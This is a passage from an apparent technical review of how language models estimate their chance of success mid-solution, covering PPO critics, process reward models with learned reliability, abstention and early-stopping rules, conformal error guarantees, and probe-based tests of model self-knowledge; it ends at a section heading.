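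In practice critics have done poorly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) compared a critic's predictions with success rates measured from 256 continuations per prefix, using DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the measured rate started low and rose to 65% over training. When the policy produced five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one close to 20% of the time for most of training, which is the rate expected by chance. Its errors also grew as the solution went on.

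The usual diagnostic, explained variance, had not revealed the problem. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 for these critics, meaning that their predictions accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. Both findings can be true if the critic mainly learns which problems are easy. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly suspect that the critic relies on memory of early steps that resemble its training data and fails to generalise to the more varied later ones.

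They instead dropped the critic and estimated each value from nine fresh continuations. These estimates were within 0.05 of the measured rate 70–90% of the time. That figure depends on most prefixes being nearly certain to succeed or fail. If the true chance is 0.5, nine continuations can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible values are 0.44 and 0.56.

Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) found in *TPPO* that the problem persists with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They took nine points along each solution, ran 128 continuations from each, and checked whether the critic's value moved in the same direction as the measured success rate between neighbouring points. The PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In one solution, the policy wrongly gave $x = 0$ as the only solution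 of an equation, and its measured chance of success dropped by 0.992 while the critic's value rose by 0.036.

Their remedy changes how the critic represents its values. By Bayes' rule, each new token $a_t$ multiplies the odds of success by a ratio:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}\times\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid\text{failure})}.$$

If the chance of success is 0.5 and the policy is three times as likely to write this token in solutions that succeed as in solutions that fail, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance becomes 0.75. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the TPPO critic outputs one increment per token, adds up the increments so far and converts the total to a probability.

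The improvement in tracking was real but small. With the same fixed policy and loss function, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic. Noise in the measured changes would keep even a perfect critic below 100%, but when Wang and colleagues kept only changes larger than one standard error, the new critic still reached only 53.9%. Training with it nonetheless raised the policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 37.5% to 45.9%, so a critic can be useful for training even if it judges individual steps poorly.

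A critic that gets small changes wrong might still give a good overall estimate, which is what a decision to stop depends on. On AIME, the TPPO critic's estimates were closer to the measured rates than the PPO critic's throughout the solution, but its error also grew towards the end. This is a drawback for self-assessment, because only the value at the end takes the whole solution into account.

### Scores that carry their own reliability

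A scorer might give 0.7 because it has learned that such prefixes succeed 70% of the time, or because it has little information about them and 0.7 is its best estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, a scorer that returns two numbers so that a user can distinguish these cases.

The mean $\mu$ is the ordinary score, which the scorer computes from its probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No". The concentration $\kappa$ comes from a small extra layer and is always positive. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha=\mu\kappa$ and $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$. This distribution describes the scorer's uncertainty about the success probability. The concentration works roughly like a number of past trials, and the standard deviation is

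$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For $K$ successes among $N$ continuations, BetaPRM's training penalty is the negative logarithm of the Beta-Binomial likelihood, the probability that the distribution assigns to that count:

$$p(K\mid N,\alpha,\beta)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. The table works this out for two prefixes with the same mean of 0.7 and for the 16 continuations per prefix in BetaPRM's training data.

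| | $\kappa=4$ | $\kappa=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| Probability of 11 successes in 16 | 0.088 | 0.195 |
| Probability of 4 successes in 16 | 0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Chance that the success probability is below 0.5 | 18% | under 0.01% |
| Chance that five further attempts all fail | 2.7% | 0.3% |

If 11 continuations succeed, close to the expected 11.2, the confident prediction receives the smaller penalty. If only 4 succeed, the confident prediction receives a much larger penalty, because it gave that result a probability 40 times lower than the cautious prediction did. Over many examples, a high concentration lowers the average penalty only for prefixes where the predicted mean is usually close to the true success rate.

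The training adds a regulariser,

$$\lambda\,\Bigl|\mu-\frac{K}{N}\Bigr|\,\kappa,\qquad \lambda=0.05,$$

which penalises confidence when the mean disagrees with the observed fraction. This term adjusts only $\kappa$, since the training holds $\mu$ fixed in it. Removing it lowered accuracy by about a point when the scorer chose among 16 solutions. But the term can only ever push the concentration down. If the true chance is exactly 0.7, chance variation alone puts the fraction from 16 continuations about 0.09 away on average, which costs a perfectly correct prediction with $\kappa = 100$ about 0.46. The learned concentration may therefore be useful for comparing prefixes without being a trustworthy statement of how wrong the mean could be.

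A single attempt has a 0.7 chance of success from either prefix, despite their different concentrations, so a rule that releases an answer whenever its expected score is positive would treat them alike. The concentration matters when the system has other options, such as trying again or collecting more evidence. Five further attempts are nine times as likely to all fail from the uncertain prefix, because its true success probability could plausibly be low.

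The BetaPRM paper tests its scorer in a setting of this kind. The system samples four solutions to a problem about an image and stops if the leading solution is far enough ahead of its rivals, given the uncertainty. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in the strongest rival and continues from there, up to 16 solutions in total. The paper compares BetaPRM with a standard scorer that uses $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as a proxy for uncertainty. This proxy depends only on the mean, so it would be 0.458 for both prefixes in the table.

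The version with learned uncertainty was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by about two points on average, and used fewer tokens in seven. With the scorer built on InternVL2.5-8B, it solved 26.0% of the MathVision problems, against 22.4% with the proxy and 21.4% with no uncertainty estimate. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the learned uncertainty, because BetaPRM's means also come from a different training method. Using BetaPRM's own means with the proxy would have isolated the value of the concentration.

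*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* also doesn't report ECE, Brier score or coverage, which is how often the measured success rate falls within the range the scorer predicts. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later measured the calibration of BetaPRM's final scores on four sets of image-based problems. The average ECE was 0.286 for BetaPRM and 0.257 for a standard scorer, so learning a separate reliability value had not made BetaPRM's scores better calibrated.

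The percentiles that Park and colleagues trained also carry information about reliability, but their method can produce a 90th percentile lower than the median, which makes no sense. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, this preserves their order, so a higher percentile can't fall below a lower one. The method learns such a map from the scorer's internal activations, and a user can then ask for any percentile without retraining.

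With the same Qwen scorer and six policies as in Park and colleagues' study, Ma and colleagues' method reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. The MATH500 figure is inflated because it includes problems from the training data. On AIME, the error was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies. A simplified version of quantile regression did worse, at 0.42 to 0.55. However, Ma and colleagues used its median as the estimate but the mean for their own method, which gives their method an advantage on this measure. Their starting errors were larger than Park and colleagues' (0.770 against 0.508 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME), so the final errors in the two studies aren't comparable.

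Whether the repair works also depends on the scorer. With ReasonEval-7B, the repair raised the squared error for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover useful uncertainty estimates from a scorer with unreliable signals.

Some verifiers write out their reasoning before judging a step, which offers another way to measure reliability. The user has the verifier judge the same step several times and measures how much the verdicts vary. *Uncertainty-aware step-wise verification with generative reward models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) builds this method on semantic entropy, which Park and colleagues describe as a way to detect a model's fabrications from inconsistencies. If a share $p$ of the verdicts are "correct", the entropy in bits is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Nine "correct" verdicts out of ten give 0.47, and an even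 split gives the maximum of 1. This method doesn't require counting successful continuations, but a verifier that makes the same mistake every time would have an entropy of 0.

### Errors from the scorer and errors from the policy

A reliability estimate can only warn about the errors it was trained to recognise. Qiao and colleagues divide the error of a step value into two parts. Let $r$ be the score, $q_1$ the success probability of the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ that of the policy now in use. Then

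$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

For example, a scorer might give 0.85 to a prefix from which the labelling policy succeeds 80% of the time and a weaker policy 50%. The scorer's own error is then 0.05, and using the weaker policy adds another 0.30. BetaPRM's concentration could reflect the 0.05 but not the 0.30, because its training data includes nothing about the weaker policy.

Both parts show up in experiments. Qiao and colleagues found that when they kept the same labelling policy, errors were scattered around zero on familiar kinds of problems but were much larger on a type of geometry problem left out of training. When they switched to a 2-billion-parameter policy, the scores became too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones.

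Their scorer, BayesianPRM, addresses the two parts separately. It has several output heads that score each prefix, and a small network that learns how much weight to give each head for each prefix. It then shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by $e^{-r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the head's score and a smaller $\tau$ makes the shift stronger. If two equally weighted heads give 0.8 and 0.4, a $\tau$ of 0.5 changes the combined score from 0.60 to 0.52.

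Average ECE was 0.186, down from 0.257 for the standard scorer, and removing either component made calibration worse on MathVision. But the downward shift is not based on the policy in use. It helps when that policy is weaker than the one used to produce the labels, but with a stronger policy it would lower scores that might already be too low. Fitting the scorer to the new policy's own results, as Park and colleagues do, takes more work but can correct errors in either direction.

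### Policies and problems in the tests

These measurements come from fairly small policies and mostly from mathematics.

| Study | Policies measured | Problems | Continuations per prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Six, 1–8 billion parameters | MATH500, AIME | 8 |
| Ma and colleagues | The same six | MATH500, AIME | 8 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B, RhoMath 1.1B | MATH, GSM8K | 256 |
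| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics training problems, AIME | 128 |
| Qiao and colleagues | InternVL3-8B, InternVL2.5-2B | Mainly mathematics with images | 16 |

Qiao and colleagues ran the test furthest from mathematics, using MMStar, a broad set of questions about images. BayesianPRM reduced ECE on MMStar by 19%, from 0.270 to 0.220, compared with 25–35% on the three mathematical sets. Wang and colleagues also trained policies to write scientific code, but they checked the critic's values only on mathematics. Park and colleagues name code and language-model agents as areas for future work.

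For a much stronger policy, how often it fails on a test set matters more than which test set is used. Overconfidence was worst on AIME because these six policies solved at most 14% of its problems in one attempt. A policy that solves nearly all of them leaves little room for overestimation, so a comparable test would need problems that it usually gets wrong. Good calibration on easier problems wouldn't show that the values are calibrated on harder ones, since Qwen-2.5-7B's ECE was 0.098 on MATH500 and 0.355 on AIME with the same scorer.

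Step values are harder to measure in practice for agents, because all of these studies return to a prefix and let the policy continue from it many times. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that written reasoning makes this easy, since researchers only have to feed the text back in, but that few other reinforcement learning environments allow it. An agent that has edited a database or sent an email has changed something outside the text. To measure its chance of success from that point, researchers would have to restore the whole environment before every continuation.

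## Can a low value tell a model when to stop and abstain?

Game-playing programs used low values to decide when to stop earlier than language models did. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, saved computation by resigning games that looked clearly lost. A resigned game doesn't show whether the program could have won, so the developers turned resignation off in a tenth of the games and let the program play those to the end. These games showed how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and it adjusted its threshold to keep that rate below 5%. Each round of self-play had 25,000 games, so about 2,500 were available for this check.

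Resigning a lost game saves only computation, because the game is lost either way. When a language model abstains, it can also avoid misleading someone with a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues reduced the error rate on school arithmetic from 14.1% to 2.7% by leaving 30% of questions unanswered. (The 12.7% error rate in their summary is for their best system, which is a different one.) The policy had learned from worked solutions, and the scorer was a process reward model trained on human step labels. For each question, the policy wrote 96 solutions and the system chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. It then withheld that answer if the highest-scoring solution leading to it fell below a threshold.

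The error rates imply the following results for every 100 questions.

| Share withheld | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.9 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 68.1 | 1.9 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 49.2 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 13.3 |

Of the 30 withheld answers, about 18 were right and 12 were wrong. The scores were still informative, since withholding 30 answers at random would catch only about 4 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a withheld one earns 0, withholding 30% is better than answering everything once a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. Going from 30% to 50% withholds 19 more right answers and catches about one more wrong one, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 16 points.

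The benefit also depended on how the policy was trained. Abstaining on 30% of questions cut the error rate fivefold for policies trained on worked solutions, but only threefold for one trained on final answers alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the scorer can rely more on the steps when right answers usually come from sound reasoning, though they say this needs further study.

This form of abstention saves no computation, because the system decides only after the policy has written all 96 solutions.

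### Abstention as an action with a reward

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the policy abstain at any token. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward $r$ between 0 and 1. This reward represents the worth of the fallback, such as a stronger model or a human expert. If $V_t$ is the success probability after $t$ tokens, the rule is to stop as soon as

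$$V_t < r.$$

If the system abstains on a share $\alpha$ of questions and has accuracy $S$ on the rest, its average reward is

$$J=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)S.$$

It is easy to see why this rule beats never abstaining. In the pens problem, the success probability fell to 0.11 after the bad subtraction. With $r = 0.3$, continuing would earn 0.11 on average and stopping earns 0.3, a gain of 0.19. As long as the value stays at or above 0.3, the rule doesn't interfere. If $\tau$ is the first point at which the value falls below $r$, the total gain over never abstaining is

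$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-V_\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the rule stops}\}\bigr],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the rule stops and 0 otherwise. This gain can't be negative, and it is positive whenever some attempts fall below $r$. The rule also does at least as well as always abstaining, since it continues only where continuing is worth at least $r$.

However, the gain from stopping may be small. Davidov and colleagues prove that if one token can change the value by at most $L$, each stop partway through a solution gains at most $L$. If the value falls from 0.31 to 0.29 and triggers a stop, the gain is only 0.01. Stopping helps most when a single mistake makes the value drop sharply.

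### The value of waiting

Stopping at the first low value can also be a mistake. Suppose $r = 0.3$ and the policy is trying a method that works one time in four. The policy's current success probability is 0.25. A few lines later, the value will be 0.85 if the method works and 0.05 if it doesn't.

| Plan | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.30 |
| Continue to the end whatever happens | 0.25 |
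| Continue for a few lines, then stop if the value is below 0.3 | 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.44 |

The rule stops immediately because 0.25 is less than 0.3. But 0.25 is the worth of continuing to the end, and the policy could also continue for a while and stop later. Davidov and colleagues call this extra worth the "option value of waiting". They compare their rule with one that makes a single decision just before token $k$, and prove that theirs can fall short by at most

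$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\tau<k\}\,\max(0,\,V_{k-1}-r)\bigr].$$

This counts the attempts their rule stopped early that would have recovered by then, weighted by how far above $r$ they would have risen. In the example it is 0.25 × (0.85 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14, which is exactly the difference between waiting and stopping now. The shortfall is zero if low values never recover. It is also zero against a rule that decides before the policy writes anything, so their rule always does at least as well as that one.

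The same reasoning raises doubts about stopping midway at all. The reward $r$ is the same no matter when the policy stops, and $J$ doesn't penalize token use. With exact values, the best plan would be to finish the reasoning and decide just before answering, when the most information is available. The case for stopping earlier therefore depends on the computation it saves.

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is the best possible when the underlying policy is optimal. The proof doesn't cover suboptimal policies, for which abstention is most useful. If rewards depend only on correctness, an optimal policy gives a right answer whenever one is possible, so it has little reason to abstain.

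### Testing the rule with a probe

These proofs assume that the success probability is known exactly. In practice, Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Theirs has about 10,000 parameters and gives a new estimate after every token. They trained it on final outcomes, as Cobbe and colleagues did with their verifier. (Whether such a probe picks up privileged self-knowledge is a separate question.)

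They tested two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against three other ways of deciding when to abstain:

- A probe of the same design made one prediction at a fixed point.
- The model answered yes or no when asked whether it could solve the problem correctly.
- A fine-tuned version of the model produced a special token to abstain or go ahead.

Each of these decided either before the solution began or after a fixed number of tokens (20 for GSM8K and 100 for OlympiadBench).

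On GSM8K, Phi-3 solved 87% of the problems and Qwen solved 88% without abstaining. When the new rule withheld answers to 70% of the problems, accuracy on the rest rose to 97.5% for Phi-3 and 99.0% for Qwen. The best method that decided after 20 tokens reached only 87.1% and 88.5%, barely better than answering everything. On OlympiadBench, Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems without abstaining. With 90% of answers withheld, its accuracy on the rest was 64% under the new rule and 34% under the best alternative. Qwen solved 43% without abstaining and reached 91% under the new rule and 75% under the best alternative.

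The new rule did better than the alternatives at every abstention rate, which shows that monitoring the whole solution beat a single early check in these comparisons. Part of the advantage may come from extra training data, because the new probe was trained on every token in each solution and the single-position probes on only one. The results also don't show how much accuracy is lost by stopping before the end, because none of the alternatives used Uesato and colleagues' approach of scoring the finished solution.

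On average, the rule stopped in the first half of the solution, even when it abstained on only 10% of problems. At that rate, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe that decided whether to abstain before the model wrote anything. At 90% abstention, it saved 92–95% as many.

The probe also worked on a test it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, and the loss was slightly larger when a probe trained on OlympiadBench was used on GSM8K. Both still beat all the alternatives. This is good evidence that the probe isn't just memorising features of one test, although both tests contain only mathematics problems.

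A smaller test applied the rule to toxic language. Davidov and colleagues had Qwen complete 500 sentence openings, and another language model, Claude, judged whether each completed sentence was toxic. The value was the chance of a non-toxic ending. The rule had to withhold 30% of the completions to remove every toxic one, while the best alternative had to withhold 60%. This suggests that the method isn't limited to mathematics, but the test covered only single sentences and depended on Claude's judgement of toxicity.

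### What abstention gives up

The high accuracy on OlympiadBench comes from answering very few problems. The table gives the results per 100 problems when the new rule withholds 90 answers.

| | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without abstention | 16 | 43 |
| Right answers among the 10 released | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Right answers with the best alternative, also releasing 10 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Right answers lost by abstaining | 9.6 | 33.9 |
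| Wrong answers avoided | 80.4 | 56.1 |
| Break-even worth of the fallback, per problem | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Qwen gets about 9 problems right instead of 43. If wrong answers do no harm, the fallback must make up for 33.9 lost right answers across 90 withheld problems, so it must be worth more than 33.9 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.38 of a right answer per problem. A person who solves half of these problems at little cost would be good enough, but a message saying "I don't know" might not be.

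Even if the fallback is worth nothing, withholding 90% of answers is better than answering everything when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points. For Phi-3, a penalty of 0.12 points is enough, because so few of its answers are right.

The break-even worth of 0.38 is the average chance of success on the withheld problems, and some of them probably had a much better chance. So 90% isn't necessarily the best abstention rate for a fallback worth slightly more than 0.38. With a fallback worth 0.4, the total reward would rise from 43 to about 45, but the system would probably do better by attempting more of the problems that Qwen was likely to solve. The gain over the best alternative is also smaller in these terms, at 1.6 more right answers per 100 problems for Qwen and 3 more for Phi-3.

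### When ranking is enough

In their main tests, Davidov and colleagues set the threshold by choosing what share of problems to withhold. For each solution, they took the lowest value the probe gave at any token. To withhold 70%, they placed the threshold so that 70% of solutions had a minimum below it. Only the order of the values matters for this method, as when a scorer chooses among solutions.

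The rule depends on ranking the values correctly. Adding random noise as large as the normal spread of the minimum values lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1–2%, and doubling the noise lowered it by 7–9%. OlympiadBench was more sensitive to noise. At every noise level tested, the rule still did better than never abstaining.

The probe's values need to be calibrated when the stopping threshold is the value of the fallback. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.38 and the probe's output is always the square of the true success probability. This ranks attempts perfectly, but an attempt with a 0.6 chance of success gets a value of 0.36, so the system stops it even though continuing is worth much more than the fallback. Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in every setting and had to convert the probe's values to observed success rates before estimating the rewards.

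A fixed abstention rate avoids this problem but creates another. A system that always withholds 30% of its answers will withhold many right ones on an easy set of questions and release many wrong ones on a hard set. A fixed rate suits a team that can take over a fixed number of cases, whereas with a calibrated threshold, the share withheld can change with the difficulty of the questions. Setting that threshold still requires an estimate of how much the fallback is worth, which depends on the helper's cost and reliability.

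### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Risk control offers a third way to set the threshold. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv's work on photographs, the user chooses a maximum error rate. Salem, Pontes and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). The procedure starts with a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, it counts the answers the system would release and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It uses the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this limit within the user's maximum.

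The upper limit allows for luck. If a system releases $n$ answers and all of them are right, the limit is

$$1-\delta^{1/n},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With $\delta = 0.05$, it takes 29 answers without a mistake to support a maximum error rate of 10%, 59 to support 5% and 299 to support 1%. This covers a single threshold chosen in advance. Testing many thresholds requires stronger evidence, since one of them could pass by chance.

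The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the test uses observed errors. But new questions must come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Salem and colleagues tested this with three language models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability each model gave its chosen option as the score. When they changed the mix of question groups, the standard method exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. A threshold that is safe on average can be unsafe for hard questions, and a new mix may contain more of them.

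The proposed solution sets separate thresholds for different topics and levels of difficulty. On one test, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22–37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of these two models abstained on every question and the other still went slightly over the limit.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) reports a similar problem when a system stops reasoning early and gives its current answer. Dong and colleagues count a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the early answer is wrong. They set thresholds to lose at most 5% of questions on one task, then used them on another. The loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks, and recalibrating on the new task brought it back under 5% in every pair. With Davidov and colleagues' threshold,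 the abstention rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the intended rate on average. But they tested it by splitting one set of problems in half, which doesn't show what would happen on a new kind of problem.

Dong, Qin and Shah also compared their learned stopping rule with giving every question the same token limit. With both held to the same 5% target, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the fixed limit saved 20.5%. The learned rule was far better on some tasks and worse on others. The system in their study couldn't give up without answering, but the comparison shows that a learned stopping rule can save many tokens and still be only slightly better on average than a fixed limit.

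Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, apply risk control to giving up as well. The model stops and answers when its confidence rises above an upper threshold, and gives up when its confidence falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the reasoning continues, so the model has to become more confident over time to avoid giving up. With a fixed lower threshold, a model whose confidence stayed level could keep reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

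To measure the harm of giving up too soon, Wang and colleagues calculate the share of current and later answers that would have been right. If the system gives up at step $t$ of at most $T$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer at step }k\text{ is right}\}.$$

Suppose the system gives up at step 4 of 10, leaving seven possible answers. The loss is 3/7, or 0.43, if the last three would have been right, but 1/7, or 0.14, if only the last would have been. In both cases, the full attempt would have succeeded. A limit of 5% on this loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the system abandons at most 5% of the problems it could have solved. Counting lost questions, as Dong, Qin and Shah do, would be closer to what most users care about.

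Changes in the incoming questions are hard to notice once a system has started to abstain, because nobody learns how the abandoned attempts would have ended. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly running both full reasoning and the stopping rule on a sample of questions. AlphaGo Zero did much the same with a tenth of its games. The check takes more work for a language model because someone has to supply the right answers to the sampled questions, whereas the rules of Go determine who won.

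### Correctness can rise and fall

Some stopping methods assume that once a model can give the right answer, further reasoning won't lead it to a wrong one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, using five open models and eight sets of questions. They interrupted the reasoning at different points and had the model answer immediately. They then measured how often answers were wrong at points after the model had already answered correctly.

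In mathematics, an answer that is right halfway through rarely becomes wrong by the end, but this is more common elsewhere. For gpt-oss-20b, the change happened 0.8% of the time on AIME problems from 2026 and 1.4% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 13.3% on difficult science questions and 9.7% on programming problems. The highest rate was 20.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on a test of made-up facts.

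Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since a model may give different answers from the same point. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by choosing random points and sampling eight answers at each. They compared the results with the best-fitting pattern in which accuracy never fell. Across pairs of earlier and later points, the average drop in accuracy was 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain, and the largest excess was 3.6 points. This suggests that accuracy sometimes falls during reasoning, but the average effect is small.

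Improvements from longer reasoning are much larger. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 38% when it answered without reasoning and 82% after full reasoning. A wrong early answer is therefore weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong. For most of the stopping methods Nguyen and colleagues examined, stopping too early caused more failures than continuing past a correct answer.

This is a good reason to base abstention on the chance of eventual success, as Davidov and colleagues do, rather than on whether the current answer is right. But the success probability can also recover after a low point, and their rule stops an attempt the first time the value is below the threshold. They tested the rule on models that write ordinary step-by-step solutions, while the models in Nguyen and colleagues' study could reason for up to 32,000 tokens. Reasoning for that long gives a model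 many more chances to correct a mistake, so waiting may help more than it did in Davidov and colleagues' tests.

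## Is the value self-knowledge, and does the model use it?

Davidov and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the value is the policy's knowledge of itself, or that the policy has any access to it. The probe that produces the value takes the policy's own activations as input, but researchers trained the probe, and the stopping rule that uses it runs outside the policy.

| Arrangement | What the value is based on | What acts on it |
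|---|---|---|
| Outside process reward model | The text | A separate system |
| Probe or value head (a small added output layer) on the policy | The policy's activations | A separate system |
| Confidence that the policy reports or acts on | Whatever the policy computes | The policy |

An outside process reward model has only the text that anyone could read, so even a very accurate one isn't introspective. The other two arrangements could be introspective, but good predictions don't prove it. A probe might predict failure on a hard problem only because the activations encode that the problem is hard, which a competent reader could tell from the question.

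*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes between information a model contains, information it uses and information it can draw on when assessing itself. A successful probe shows only that the model contains the information.

### What would count as introspection

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives a model information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation or less. They reject a looser definition, which requires only that a model's report of an internal state be accurate and partly caused by that state. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person's report of a fever would be accurate and partly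 caused by the fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well.

Their experiment used a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. They prompted four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models' judgments of their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' judgments of it, and both were no better than chance.

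Outside this kind of task, the evidence for self-knowledge is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answers. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour was better at it than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But a model's judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

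### Own activations against another model's

The natural test of self-knowledge about correctness is to train two probes to predict whether the policy will answer a question correctly, one on the policy's activations and the other on a different model's activations for the same question. If the policy's activations contain privileged self-knowledge, the probe trained on them should predict more accurately.

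Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three datasets that test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes were linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of the question. On the full test sets, a model's own probe had no consistent advantage. Only Gemma's own probe did slightly better on factual questions, and Gemma's activations were also good at predicting the other models' answers, so they may have represented the questions better.

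Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models masked an effect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that predicts whether Llama will be right can therefore often predict whether Gemma will be right too, even if it contains nothing specific to Gemma. The researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

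On these disagreement subsets, each model's own probe outperformed probes on other models in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics. The table shows results from a follow-up that added the larger Qwen-3-32B. Each value is the own probe's AUROC minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

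| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This seems to be the own probe's lead as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, so the gain in AUROC itself is less than 0.05. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Neither probe would help much in deciding which answers to withhold. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the lead to 0.081, but Gemma's own probe still reaches only about 0.56.

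The disagreement subsets also put the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Llama's activations reveal whether Llama remembers a fact. This information usually helps to predict Gemma's answers too, so the outside probe learns to rely on it, but it is misleading on every question where the two models disagree. The own probe's lead is therefore good evidence that activations contain some model-specific information about factual recall, but it overstates the benefit on an ordinary mix of questions.

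The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because whether a model remembers who won a particular award depends on what it learned in training, while the difficulty of an algebra problem depends more on the problem. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the own probe's lead was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25–40% of the way through the network, where earlier research had found signs of memory retrieval. In mathematics, the own probe had no consistent lead at any depth.

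These probes read the question before the model had written any reasoning, so the results don't show whether step values reflect self-knowledge. The result for mathematics could change in either direction once the policy starts writing. A visible arithmetic slip helps an outside reader as much as it helps the policy's own probe. But the policy's activations might also contain information that isn't yet in the text about how it will continue, such as a method it is about to try.

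### The missing test on a partial solution

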